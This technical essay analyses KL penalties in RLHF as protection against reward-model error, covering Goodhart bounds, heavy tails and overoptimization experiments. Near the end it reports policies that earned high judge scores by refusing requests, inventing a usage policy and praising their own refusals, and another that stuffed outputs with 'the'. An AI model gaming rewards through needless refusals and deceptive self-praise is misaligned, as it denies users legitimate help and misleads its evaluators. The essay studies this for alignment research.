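Ortega and Lee point out that the single expression β log E[exp(r/β)] covers every case if β can be negative. It approaches the maximum payoff as β approaches zero from above, and the minimum as β approaches zero from below. When β is far from zero in either direction, the expression is close to the mean. The multiplier criterion is the case where β is negative, with β = −θ. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) describes the extremes as a friendly environment that picks the agent's best outcome and a hostile one that picks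 its worst.

The game with a reward adversary is a second description of the KL-penalized problem, so it has the same value. The three compare as follows:

| | KL-penalized policy | Multiplier criterion | Reward game |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who makes the change | The agent | Nature | The reward adversary |
| What changes | Probabilities of actions, from π0 to π | Probabilities of outcomes, from P to Q | Rewards of actions, from r to r − Δ |
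| Who pays | The agent, β KL(π‖π0) | Nature, θ KL(Q‖P) | The adversary, β log E_π0[exp(Δ/β)] |
| Effect of a larger coefficient | The agent stays closer to π0 | Nature stays closer to P | The adversary can cut rewards further |
| Value for payoffs 0 and 2, coefficient 1 | 1.434 | 0.566 | 1.434 |

Lowering θ therefore gives more robustness to a wrong model, while raising β gives more robustness to wrong rewards.

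An agent also randomizes for different reasons under the two criteria. Suppose one bet pays 2 if an event happens and 0 otherwise, while a second pays 2 if the event doesn't happen and 0 otherwise. Each is worth 0.566 to the multiplier agent. If the agent tosses a fair coin to choose between them, and nature has to set the event's probability before the toss, the bets offset each other. The expected payoff is then 1 whatever probability nature sets, so randomizing raises the value to 1. If both bets pay on the same event, tossing a coin gains nothing. A KL-penalized policy with a 50/50 reference policy chooses 50/50 in both cases, because it depends only on each bet's expected reward, and these are equal.

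### Where the reward adversary belongs

The reward game seems related to the multiplier criterion because each has an imagined opponent who incurs a penalty for doing harm. The classification below is inferred from the definitions and is not a result from these papers.

In decision theory terms, the uncertain state of the world is the true reward function r̃ = r − Δ, each policy is an act, and its payoff in that state is E_π[r̃]. The adversary incurs a penalty of β log E_π0[exp((r − r̃)/β)] for choosing r̃, which is an exponential average of the change in rewards. This penalty is not a KL divergence between two beliefs, because the game includes no belief about which reward functions are likely. The reference policy π0 in the average is a distribution over actions. A multiplier criterion for wrong rewards would need a distribution P over reward functions, which some fine-tuning methods supply.

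The reward game is closer to the broader variational family, which allows many forms of cost. It doesn't quite fit that family either, because Maccheroni and colleagues' costs are never negative, while the adversary's cost is negative if the adversary raises every reward. The version with a fixed set avoids this problem because the agent maximizes its worst expected reward over all Δ with E_π0[exp(Δ/β)] ≤ 1, which is a maxmin criterion.

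Hansen and Sargent's two versions gave the bet different values, 0.566 and 0.238. The two versions of the reward game, however, always give the same value, because the adversary can bring its penalty to zero by adding a constant to Δ. Nature can't make an equivalent change, because probabilities must add up to 1.

A maxmin criterion gives no reward function in the set more weight than another. The set depends only on β and π0, so it doesn't shrink as the designer gathers evidence about the reward. An economist who holds the detection-error probability fixed raises θ as the data accumulate, but a designer would have to change β by hand, and the theory gives no rule for doing so.

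### Pessimism about chance over many steps

The multiplier criterion extends naturally to uncertain dynamics. At each step, nature replaces the transition probabilities p with p̃ and pays θ KL(p̃‖p). The long-run value of a state satisfies

V(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + γ min over p̃ of ( E_p̃[V(s′)] + θ KL(p̃‖p) ) },

and by the closed form this equals

V(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) − γθ log E_p[exp(−V(s′)/θ)] }.

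The multiplier criterion's penalty depends on what the agent stands to lose, whereas a penalty on the policy does not. The robot on the wet ledge slips 10% of the time. If a slip means a loss of 10 and θ = 10, an ordinary agent subtracts 1 for the risk, before discounting, and a multiplier agent subtracts 1.59. If the loss is 100, the ordinary agent subtracts 10 and the multiplier agent subtracts 77, because the slip is almost certain under the worst-case belief. The choice of θ needs care because it can produce penalties this large.

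Nature responds here to the action that the agent has actually taken, so randomizing doesn't help, and some deterministic policy is optimal.

Without discounting, the steps combine into a simple formula. For any fixed choice of actions, exp(−V(s)/θ) equals exp(−r/θ) times the expected value of exp(−V(s′)/θ). Applying this repeatedly multiplies the exponentials together, so the value at the start is

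V = −θ log E_p[exp(−R/θ)],

where R is the total reward. The agent is maximizing the expected value of −exp(−R/θ), an exponential utility function. Control theorists call this risk-sensitive control, and they studied it well before economists did. Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues trace Hansen and Sargent's criterion to a 1973 paper by Jacobson and a later extension to random disturbances by Petersen, James and Dupuis (2000). Osogami proved the equivalence for Markov decision processes in 2012.

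With discounting, the exponentials no longer multiply together as simply. QuantEcon reports that Hansen, Sargent and Tallarini adapted the earlier criteria in 1999 so that a discounting agent follows the same decision rule at every date. QuantEcon's *Certainty Equivalence and Model Uncertainty* describes the result for problems with linear dynamics and quadratic rewards. The agent forecasts with a probability distribution deliberately tilted toward outcomes that are bad for it, then acts as if the forecasts were certain.

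### Optimism about chance

A KL penalty can also have the opposite effect and make an agent too hopeful. This happens in control as inference, which treats the choice of actions as a problem in probability: given that things went well, what did the agent probably do? A trajectory is a whole sequence of states and actions, and P0 is the distribution of trajectories when the agent follows π0. The method multiplies the probability of each trajectory by exp(R/β) and renormalizes. By the usual tilting argument, the result is the distribution q that maximizes

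E_q[R] − β KL(q‖P0).

The trouble is that q describes the environment's behavior as well as the agent's. Trajectories with lucky transitions earn high rewards, so tilting makes luck more likely, as if the agent could buy good fortune by paying a KL penalty. The value of an action becomes

r(s, a) + β log E_p[exp(V(s′)/β)],

where an ordinary agent would use r(s, a) + E_p[V(s′)].

With β = 10, a KL-penalized agent values a lottery ticket that pays 100 one time in a thousand as much as a sure reward of 31.4, although the ticket's expected payoff is 0.1. The tilted distribution gives the ticket a 95.7% chance of winning. A multiplier agent with θ = 10 would value the ticket at 0.01.

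Smaller stakes show the same pattern. Suppose an agent chooses between a sure reward of 1.2 and the bet on 0 or 2, with a 50/50 reference policy and both coefficients equal to 1:

| How the agent treats chance | Value of the bet | How often it takes the bet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nature changes the odds and pays | 0.566 | 34.7% |
| The odds stay fixed | 1 | 45.0% |
| The penalty covers whole trajectories | 1.434 | 55.8% |

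All three agents pay the same KL penalty for leaving the reference policy. They differ only in how they treat events outside their control.

The solution is to let q change the agent's actions but not the transitions. The transition probabilities then cancel in the ratio of q to P0, which leaves the sum of log(π/π0) over the steps. The objective becomes the ordinary KL-penalized one, which takes an expectation over the random transitions. Sergey Levine's 2018 tutorial on control as inference explains both the problem and this solution.

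The two kinds of penalty are identical when the dynamics are deterministic. This is the case when a language model writes a single response, because each new state is just the text so far plus the token it has chosen. Penalizing whole responses therefore causes no optimism, as long as the penalty applies to each prompt separately and can't make easy prompts more likely. The dynamics are random when the next state also depends on a user's reply or a program's output, and the penalty should then cover only the tokens that the model writes.

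## How much reward-model error the KL penalty covers in preference fine-tuning

Preference fine-tuning is the simplest setting for the reward game because the dynamics of writing a single response are known and only the reward can be wrong. We can find out how much reward-model error the KL penalty covers by replacing the adversary's Δ with the reward model's actual error e.

### The guarantee

If r is the proxy reward, the true reward is r − e. For any policy π and any β above zero,

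E_π[r − e] ≥ E_π[r] − β KL(π‖π0) − β log E_π0[exp(e/β)].

The earlier bound for an arbitrary Δ also applies to the reward model's error e, which is the learned reward minus the true reward. By the Donsker–Varadhan formula, E_π[e] is at most β KL(π‖π0) + β log E_π0[exp(e/β)]. The expected true reward is therefore at least the training objective (the expected learned reward minus β KL(π‖π0)) minus β log E_π0[exp(e/β)]. This last term depends on the reference policy but not on the trained one. The bound holds even if training stops short of the optimum, and it assumes nothing about how the error relates to the quality of a response. It holds for each prompt, and therefore on average over prompts.

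Adding a constant to a reward model's scores doesn't change the guarantee, so we can choose a constant for each prompt that makes the error average zero over the reference model's responses. Because the exponential function is convex, the guarantee is then lower than the KL-penalized score unless the error is zero everywhere. Real reward models always have some error, so with these constants their errors fall outside the fixed robust set that Brekelmans and colleagues describe.

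### Gaussian errors

If the error has a normal distribution with variance s² under the reference policy, the price is s²/(2β).

Suppose the true reward and the error are independent under the reference policy, each normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The proxy reward, their sum, then has variance 2. Tilting a normal distribution by exp(r/β) moves its mean by the variance divided by β, so at β = 0.5 the optimal policy raises the mean proxy reward by 4. Half of this increase is true reward and half is error. The KL divergence is 4²/(2 × 2) = 4 nats, and the error term β log E[exp(error/β)], with the expectation taken under the reference policy, is 1. The guaranteed gain in true reward is therefore 4 − 0.5 × 4 − 1 = 1, half the actual gain of 2.

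The guarantee is lower than the actual gain because it must hold even for a policy that uses all 4 nats of KL divergence to exploit the reward model's error, and this policy uses only 2 that way. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves an upper bound on the gain in true reward when the reward model overrates responses. In this example, that bound is 3.

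Independence makes this case easier than it looks. The tilting factor exp(r/β) splits into one factor for the true reward and one for the error, so the true reward rises exactly as much as it would with a perfect reward model. The error only adds to the KL divergence. When the two are correlated, the results can be very different. In each row below, the true reward has a variance of 1 and β is 0.5:

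| Error variance | Covariance of error and true reward | Rise in proxy reward | KL (nats) | Rise in true reward | Guaranteed rise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | −0.75 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −1.5 | 4 | 4 | −1 | −2 |

A negative covariance means the reward model tends to overrate bad responses and underrate good ones. In the second row, the policy improves, but the guarantee is lower than what the reference model already achieves. In the third row, the policy gets worse. A designer who sees only the proxy reward and the KL divergence can't tell the third case from the first, because both numbers are the same in the two cases.

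### What choosing β for robustness would require

The coefficient in the guarantee can differ from the β used in training. For a policy with a KL divergence of K nats, the error is at most bK + s²/(2b) for any positive coefficient b. This bound is smallest at b = s/√(2K), where it equals s√(2K). Mroueh derives this inequality for any quantity with tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, and uses it to explain why the proxy reward tends to grow with the square root of KL. For the error in the first row, using the smallest bound raises the guarantee from 1 to 1.17.

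We can use the tighter limit to look for the safest β. (The calculations that follow are not in Mroueh's paper.) Let σ be the standard deviation of the proxy reward over the reference model's responses, which a designer can measure. If the proxy reward is normal, the optimal policy raises it by σ²/β at a KL of σ²/(2β²), so the guaranteed gain is

σ(σ − s)/β.

With Gaussian errors, no intermediate β is best. If the error varies less than the proxy reward does, the guaranteed gain grows without limit as β shrinks, so by this formula the weakest possible penalty is best. If the error varies more, the guaranteed gain is negative at every β, and the safest policy is the reference model itself.

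An intermediate β can be best if the error has a heavier tail. For tails between Gaussian and exponential, Mroueh's limit becomes s√(2K) + cK, where c measures how slowly the tail falls off. The guaranteed gain is then largest at

β = cσ/(σ − s),

as long as s is less than σ. With the variances in the first row, the best β is 0.34 if c = 0.1 and 1.71 if c = 0.5, and the guaranteed gains are 0.86 and 0.17. The right penalty is proportional to c, so a designer would need to know how the error behaves on rare responses. A test of how often a reward model correctly ranks two ordinary responses, like the ones OpenAI ran for InstructGPT, says little about that.

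### Rare flaws and common ones

Reward error with a very small variance can still exceed the KL penalty by a large amount. Suppose a reward model scores every response correctly except for one in 100,000, which it overrates by 10. The variance of the error is 0.001. At β = 0.5, the Gaussian formula gives 0.001 as the most by which a policy's expected reward error can exceed its KL penalty, but the actual maximum is 4.24.

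*GARDO*, a paper on image generators that exploit their reward models, has a formula that helps to explain this. *GARDO* (2025) compares the probabilities of two outputs, y1 and y2, under the optimal policy:

π*(y1)/π*(y2) = π0(y1)/π0(y2) × exp((r(y1) − r(y2))/β)

Overrating a response by b therefore multiplies its odds by exp(b/β). Suppose all responses are in fact equally good and the reference model gives the overrated one a probability of exp(−ℓ). The optimal policy then gives it a probability of 50% when b reaches a threshold of about βℓ. For a response with a reference probability of one in 100,000, ℓ is 11.51, and the threshold at β = 0.5 is 5.76. The optimal policy gives this response a probability of 2.9% when b = 4 and 92% when b = 7. If the overrated response is actually worse than the others by h, the threshold rises to βℓ + h.

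The KL penalty's protection against a flaw depends on the total probability, under the reference model, of all the responses that share it. A specific string of gibberish might have an ℓ in the hundreds. But if a tenth of the reference model's answers are padded, the ℓ for padding is only 2.3, and at β = 0.5, overrating padding by 1.15 is enough to make more than half of the tuned model's responses padded. The penalty therefore protects strongly against text that the reference model would almost never write, but weakly against flaws that are already common in its responses.

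Bounding the reward limits the effect of very rare flaws. If both the proxy and the true reward lie between 0 and 1, the proxy can overrate a response by at most 1. At β = 0.1, flaws that appear in far fewer than one in 22,000 of the reference model's responses then have little effect. The general inequality is much less informative here. For errors between −1 and 1 that average zero, it limits the error to √(2K), which reaches the maximum possible error of 1 when K is half a nat. However, Mroueh notes that most reward models are unbounded because their last layer is linear.

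### Heavy-tailed errors

When errors have no upper bound, the KL penalty's protection depends on whether their probability falls fast enough as they grow. Responses overrated by more than t have total reference probability P(e > t), so their ℓ is −log P(e > t). The penalty keeps the policy from concentrating on them as long as βℓ exceeds t. If the error is heavy-tailed, t eventually exceeds βℓ however large β is. E_π0[exp(e/β)] is then infinite for every β, which makes the guarantee vacuous.

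*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the failure is real, so the infinite bound is not just the result of a weak proof. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Their Theorem 1 concerns any heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean. It states that another distribution can have a mean as high as we like while its KL divergence from the first is as small as we like. The proof raises the probability of values above t to c/t, for some constant c, and scales down the probability of everything else to make room. This adds at least about c to the mean. The KL divergence is roughly

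(c/t) × log( (c/t) / P(X > t) ),

and it shrinks to zero as t grows, because in a heavy tail −log P(X > t) grows more slowly than t.

For example, suppose P(X > t) = t^−3 and c = 10. The table compares the KL divergence with that for an exponential tail, P(X > t) = e^−t, which is light:

| t | New probability of exceeding t | KL with tail t^−3 | KL with tail e^−t |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
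| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

In every case the mean rises by at least about 10. With the heavy tail it rises by about 15, because values above t average 1.5t. The KL stays near 10 nats with the exponential tail, but with the heavy tail the same gain requires almost no KL if the policy shifts toward rarer and more extreme errors.

Theorem 2 covers the light-tailed case, in which a bound on the KL divergence also bounds the mean, and the change in the mean goes to zero as the KL divergence does. This also follows from the Donsker–Varadhan formula if the coefficient is large enough to make the exponential average finite.

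Theorem 3 extends Theorem 1 to language models. Because the dynamics are deterministic and the reward depends only on the finished text, any distribution over whole responses corresponds to some policy over tokens. If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, a policy can have an arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no KL divergence from that model.

Kwa and colleagues combine these results to show that if the true reward is light-tailed and errors make the proxy reward heavy-tailed, there are policies whose proxy reward goes to infinity while their KL divergence from the reference model goes to zero. By Theorem 2, their true reward approaches the reference model's. The paper calls this outcome "catastrophic Goodhart" because the unlimited gain in proxy reward brings no real improvement, although the policy ends up no worse than the reference model.

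### A limit on the damage

Theorem 2 also points to a second kind of protection, which doesn't depend on the reward error. If the true reward is normal with variance v under the reference policy, a policy with a KL of K nats from the reference can lower the average true reward by at most √(2vK). With v = 1, the two heavy-tailed policies in the table can lower it by at most 0.55 and 0.02, even though the guarantee based on the proxy reward is useless for them. This limit holds however wrong the reward model is, but it doesn't guarantee any improvement over the reference policy.

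*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) similarly calls KL control a "last-resort hedge", which limits the damage a bad proxy can do but does not make the proxy more accurate.

However, a KL penalty discourages divergence from the reference policy without capping it. When the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, its soft value is infinite, so the KL-penalized objective has no maximum and the result depends on how training proceeds. Kwa and colleagues think the proxy reward and the KL are more likely to both grow without limit than the KL is to go to zero. If both grow, the true reward might grow too.

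They are more pessimistic about the common practice of adjusting β during training to keep the KL near a target. They imagine a policy that can vary the quality of its ordinary responses, how often it exploits an error, and how extreme those exploits are. More extreme exploits increase the KL, so the policy has to reduce it elsewhere to stay near the target. Once the proxy reward is large, making ordinary responses worse lowers that reward much less than exploiting the error less often would. They therefore expect the true reward to end up close to the reference model's.

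Kwa and colleagues also produced the failure in actual training. They fine-tuned Pythia 1B, a small open language model, using a reward model's score as the true reward. They created the proxy reward by adding a heavy-tailed error based on how many times the word "the" appeared. An automatic controller adjusted β toward a KL target of 0.5. Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text with more uses of "the" than usual. Later it filled its responses with the word, and the proxy reward passed one billion. This shows that ordinary training can find such a policy, though the error in this experiment was designed to be heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues note that clipping the reward would have prevented the failure.

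Clipping the reward has its own risks when the true reward is heavy-tailed. For example, a stock-trading agent can make rare, enormous gains and losses, and a clipped reward would give it no reason to take the largest ones into account.

### Light-tailed, independent errors

Theorem 4 gives the positive result that the true reward of the optimal policy goes to infinity as β goes to zero if the error and the true reward are independent and light-tailed, the true reward has no upper bound, and the proxy reward has a continuous distribution.

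The last step of the printed proof appears to assume this conclusion, but splitting exp(r/β) as in the Gaussian example proves it directly. With independent errors, the optimal policy reweights the distribution of true reward by exp(true reward/β), just as it would with a perfect reward model. As β shrinks, this reweighting raises the average true reward above any fixed level. The argument requires tails lighter than exponential, because with an exponential tail the KL-penalized objective has no maximum once β is small enough.

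By the theorem, when the error is light-tailed and independent, a weaker penalty always leads to a higher true reward. Robustness to such error therefore can't justify keeping β above zero.

### Measuring the tails

To see which theorem applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues measured the reward distributions of two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. They used each to score 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. They also used Starling to score 16,000 sequences of up to 133 tokens generated by Llama 2 7B-chat.

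The Pythia model's scores on random tokens were close to normal, and so were Starling's on the generated text. Starling's scores on random tokens had a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution, but the tests didn't clearly show whether that tail was light or heavy. Kwa and colleagues give more weight to the generated text, since a chat model is a more realistic reference policy than random tokens, and conclude that both reward models are probably light-tailed. They measured the reward rather than the error, so in principle a heavy-tailed true reward and a heavy-tailed error could cancel out to give a light-tailed sum, but they consider this unlikely.

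A sample of 16,000 responses is too small to reveal flaws much rarer than one in 16,000, and those flaws matter when β is small. At β = 0.1, an overrating of 2 is enough to make a flaw common even if it appears in only two of every billion responses. To look further into the tail, Kwa and colleagues ran an automated search for token sequences that Starling scores highly. The highest-scoring one they found scored 2.24, but Llama 2 gave it a log probability of about −1,340 nats.

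The paper then considers a policy that outputs that sequence 1% of the time and otherwise copies Llama 2. Its KL divergence is 0.01 × (1,339.70 − 4.61) = 13.35 nats. The paper gives the gain in reward as 0.01 × (2.2377 − 0.3329) = 0.02571, but this product is 0.01905. The printed result is correct only if the average reward of Llama 2's responses is −0.3329, so the paper probably omitted a minus sign. The gain is tiny either way. If the scores are normally distributed, a KL divergence of 13.35 nats could allow a gain of more than five standard deviations.

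This is reassuring about that sequence, but the search aimed for high reward, and the dangerous responses also have a reasonable probability. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't search all of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences.

### Errors that depend on quality

Theorem 4 requires independence, which Kwa and colleagues say real reward models seem to violate. They suggest this is why overoptimization occurs even though reward models look light-tailed. Responses with large errors may have features that the reward model scores highly but people dislike.

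Even when the error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of true reward, optimizing the proxy reward can fail to increase the true reward without limit. In one counterexample, the true reward is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The error is normal with mean 0 and variance 4 when the true reward is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The counterexample models optimization as keeping only the responses with a proxy reward above t. If the errors were independent of the true reward and had sufficiently light tails, the average true reward of these responses would grow without limit as t rises. Here it doesn't, because large errors are far more likely than equally large true rewards, and only mediocre responses have errors. At high t, most of the responses kept are therefore mediocre ones with large errors.

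Kwa and colleagues give the limit of the average true reward as 0, but it should be 1. Among the mediocre responses, those with a true reward close to 1 need the smallest error to pass the threshold, so they dominate as t rises. The point of the example still holds because the true reward stops improving.

The KL penalty leads to the same limit. At β = 0.5, the optimal policy raises the true reward by 0.49, compared with 2 under a perfect reward model. As β goes to zero, the gain approaches 1. The guarantee at β = 0.5 is 0.27, so it still ensures that the true reward improves in a case that Theorem 4 doesn't cover.

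In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the tail of the error's distribution determines whether overoptimizing a measure is useless for the goal or harmful to it. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, drop that paper's assumption that errors are independent of the goal. As in the counterexample, they model optimization by keeping only the cases where the measure exceeds a threshold m.

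When the goal and the error are jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c, the average goal grows in proportion to

m × (a + c)/(a + b + 2c).

If the goal varies more than the error, a + c must be positive, so raising the measure always raises the goal. The same sum determines the effect under a KL penalty, where the true reward rises by (a + c)/β. The sum is −0.5 in the last row of the earlier table, so that policy gets worse. A light-tailed reward model can therefore still do harm if its errors vary more than the true reward and have a strong enough negative correlation with it.

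In Majka and El-Mhamdi's second case, the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be largest when the goal is low, so the average goal falls to its minimum as selection on the measure gets stricter. In one version, the goal starts with an average of 1, and keeping only cases where the measure exceeds 100 lowers that average to about 0.0001. About one case in 10,000 passes that threshold, so the selection has a KL of 9.2 nats. In this family of examples, a lighter tail makes the goal fall faster, because an error of a given size then occurs with an even lower goal, so the weight of the tail alone doesn't determine how much harm an error does.

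### Divergences that penalize rare, large departures

KL fails with heavy tails because it averages the log ratio under the new policy. Making an event a million times more likely adds very little to the KL if the event is still rare afterward. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, study the Rényi divergence instead:

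D_α(π‖π0) = (1/(α − 1)) × log E_π0[(π/π0)^α]

The Rényi divergence becomes KL as α approaches 1, and a higher α gives more weight to large probability ratios. In the example with tail t^−3, the two policies have KL divergences of 0.15 and 0.0003 nats, but their Rényi divergences with α = 2 are 11.5 and 18.4. Getting the gain from further into the tail therefore no longer reduces the divergence.

Their main theorem for fine-tuning covers rewards whose tails fall off at least as fast as exp(−t^θ), up to scaling. If θ is below 1, the tails can be heavy, but they are still lighter than a power law such as t^−3. For any such reward, a policy at a fixed Rényi divergence from the reference model can raise the expected reward by only a finite amount. This bound doesn't go to zero as the divergence does, so it rules out unlimited inflation but not moderate inflation. The bound applies to the proxy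 reward, not to its error. Bounding the error in the same way would require assuming that the error itself has such a tail.

Zhang and colleagues tested this with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and a small reward model, using a larger reward model as the true reward. They made the small model's reward heavy-tailed by raising its absolute value to the 6th, 8th or 10th power and keeping its sign, which leaves the ranking of responses unchanged. The larger reward model's score rose and then collapsed with a KL penalty, but generally rose and leveled off with Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10.

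Part of the difference may come from penalty strength, because they used a coefficient of 1 throughout and the Rényi divergence for these orders is never smaller than KL. The heavy tail was also artificial. Like Kwa and colleagues, they report that common open reward models often look light-tailed on familiar prompts. But in a second experiment, they trained a model to attack a reward model with unusual token sequences, and large rewards became much more frequent than a normal distribution would predict, more so under KL than under the Rényi penalties. A reward model that looks light-tailed on ordinary text can therefore behave differently once training moves the policy away from such text.

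### Reward shift

The guarantee measures the error on the reference model's responses. In practice, the data for the reward model may come from other prompts or a mixture of older models. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, take this into account by measuring the error on the reward model's own training distribution. Their bound for the reward error is

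|E_π[e]| ≤ √(1 + χ²) × √(average e² on the training distribution),

where χ² is a divergence between the trained policy's prompts and responses and those in the reward model's training data. The first factor grows as the policy moves into territory where the reward model saw little data. Tang and colleagues split it further into one part for the change in prompts and one for the change in responses, which have different causes and different remedies.

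The bound needs only a finite average squared error, so it works for many heavy-tailed errors. But it grows very quickly with the KL. In the first Gaussian example, where the KL is 4 nats and the error rises by 2, the bound allows the error to reach 54.6. More generally, if the reward model's training data came from the reference policy on the same prompts, the first factor is at least exp(K/2). With rewards between 0 and 1 and a typical error of 0.1, the bound is no better than the trivial limit of 1 once the KL reaches 4.6 nats.

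A small KL does not keep this factor small either. The heavy-tailed policy with a KL of 0.15 nats has a χ² of about 100,000. To control the factor, a designer would have to penalize χ² itself, as some fine-tuning methods do. The average squared error is also hard to measure, because it depends on the true rewards and the designer has only people's preferences between responses.

*Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (2026) derives bounds for KL-regularized fine-tuning using a different method, algorithmic stability, which measures how much the result of training depends on individual data points. Tang and colleagues point out that the paper assumes a linear reward model and an exactly computed KL.

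### Clipped KL

Actual training runs estimate the KL from sampled responses. A few responses can have huge log ratios and make the estimate unstable, so a common remedy is to clip each log ratio to the range from −τ to τ. Tang and colleagues show that this changes the objective by at most

β × E_π[ max(|log(π/π0)| − τ, 0) ].

Collecting more data doesn't reduce this difference, because it is a change in what training optimizes and not an error in measuring it.

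Clipping also weakens the protection against reward-model errors on rare responses. If a policy always gives a response with reference probability exp(−ℓ), the exact penalty is βℓ, but the clipped penalty is at most βτ. Overrating the response by more than βτ is therefore enough to make it worth exploiting, however rare it was under the reference policy. With β = 0.1 and τ = 10, a sequence with a reference log-probability of −1,340 nats has a penalty of 1 instead of 134.

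Tang and colleagues recommend setting τ according to the amount of data available. Their rule balances the noise from large log ratios against the change in the objective, and it clips a smaller share of responses as the sample grows. With four responses per prompt and 95% confidence, it clips about 4.4% of responses for 10,000 prompts and about 0.44% for a million. They designed the rule to estimate the objective accurately, not to make the policy robust. Many of the clipped responses are ones that the policy makes far more likely than the reference model does, and the adversary in the reward game lowers the reward most for these responses.

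## What fine-tuning experiments show about the KL penalty

Researchers can test whether the guarantee describes what happens in practice. If it does, a penalized policy should earn more true reward than an unpenalized one that stopped training at the same KL. At a given KL, the limit on reward error is the same however training reached the policy, so of two policies at the same KL, the one with the higher proxy reward has the higher guaranteed true reward. The exact KL-penalized optimum has the highest proxy reward of any policy at its KL, because a policy that beat it there would also beat it on the penalized objective.

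If training were ideal, early stopping would give the same policies as a KL penalty. Suppose each step finds the policy that maximizes expected reward minus 1/η times the KL from the previous policy. By the tilting formula, each step multiplies every response's probability by exp(ηr) and renormalizes. After n steps, the policy is π0 tilted by exp(nηr), which is exactly the KL-penalized optimum for β = 1/(nη). For example, twenty steps with η = 0.1 and no penalty toward π0 give the same policy as training to convergence with β = 0.5. Any advantage of the penalty over early stopping must therefore come from the ways real training falls short of this ideal.

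### The gold reward-model experiments

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the comparison affordable by replacing human labelers with the 6-billion-parameter InstructGPT reward model, whose "gold" score counted as the true reward. This model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90% of them. They then optimized against each proxy with PPO, usually with no KL penalty, and with best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-n sampling has a KL of log n − (n − 1)/n.

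In both cases the gold score rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. With d for the square root of the KL, these formulas fit the gold score:

best-of-n: d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: d(a − b log d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy model. The first curve returns to the starting score at four times the KL of its peak, and the second at about 7.4 times. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. Larger proxy models had a smaller b, so gold scores declined more slowly. A policy with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL as one with 1.2 billion.

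The decline means the errors were not just independent, normally distributed noise. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to responses unlike those the proxy model was trained on.

The test of the penalty kept the policy and the proxy model at 1.2 billion parameters each and varied β. At a given KL, the penalized runs had higher proxy scores than the unpenalized ones, as the theory predicts, but their gold scores were no better. The gold score depended only on the KL, and the penalty just made the gold score level off sooner, which the paper compares to early stopping.

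This doesn't contradict the guarantee, which is only a lower limit. The penalty raised that limit by raising the proxy reward at each KL divergence, but in this experiment all of the extra proxy reward was error. Gao and colleagues warn that the result may be particularly sensitive to training settings, and they mostly used PPO's defaults. PPO also limits how far each update moves from a recent policy, so even the runs without a KL penalty were somewhat restrained. Gao and colleagues couldn't explain why this indirect restraint seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty.

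Early stopping is still useful because a designer without a gold score can't see where it peaks, and a run with no penalty may go well past that point. In the InstructGPT project, Ouyang and colleagues found that human ratings were poor with β at 0 and at 2, and best at around 0.01 to 0.02. That is a good reason to use some penalty, but the finished models presumably differed in their KL from the supervised model, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the penalty from the effect of that distance.

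### Later tests with model judges

More recent experiments broadly agree with Gao and colleagues, though few of them compare policies at equal KL. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used the open model gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge and trained smaller Qwen3 models to imitate its scores. When the smaller judges gave a score without reasoning first, policies trained against them showed the familiar pattern of rising proxy scores and falling gold scores. The researchers left out the KL penalty by default because they didn't find that it improved performance.

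Their other main result is a warning about gold judges in general. Policies trained against judges that did reason before scoring earned very high gold scores by deception. They refused the request, invented a usage policy that it supposedly violated, and praised their own refusal. This fooled the gold judge. It also fooled GPT-4.1 on a public benchmark, where an 8-billion-parameter model beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time in creative writing. When the proxy and gold judges share an error, the gold score counts it as true reward. Gao and colleagues' test has the same limitation, so it can't show whether a KL penalty helps against shared errors.

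*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) varied β when training Pythia 1B to summarize posts. A larger β kept the policy at a lower KL, but a method that suppresses updates where the reward model is unreliable reached a higher peak gold reward at a moderate KL. The paper attributes this to the KL penalty controlling how far the policy moves but treating all directions alike.

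Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, replaced the KL penalty with a penalty on the size of the training gradient. They argue that policies often exploit narrow peaks in the proxy reward, where a small change in the policy changes the score sharply. Their method did better than a KL penalty whether the reward came from a reward model, from rules for mathematics or from a language model acting as judge. The theory behind it assumes continuous actions and doesn't cover broad regions where the proxy is wrong.

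Ackermann and colleagues also got better summaries by keeping the KL penalty but periodically resetting the reference policy to the current one. However, resetting weakens the robustness argument. The guarantee then depends on the reward's error on the new reference policy's responses, and if the policy has already learned to exploit a flaw in the reward, many of those responses will exploit it too.

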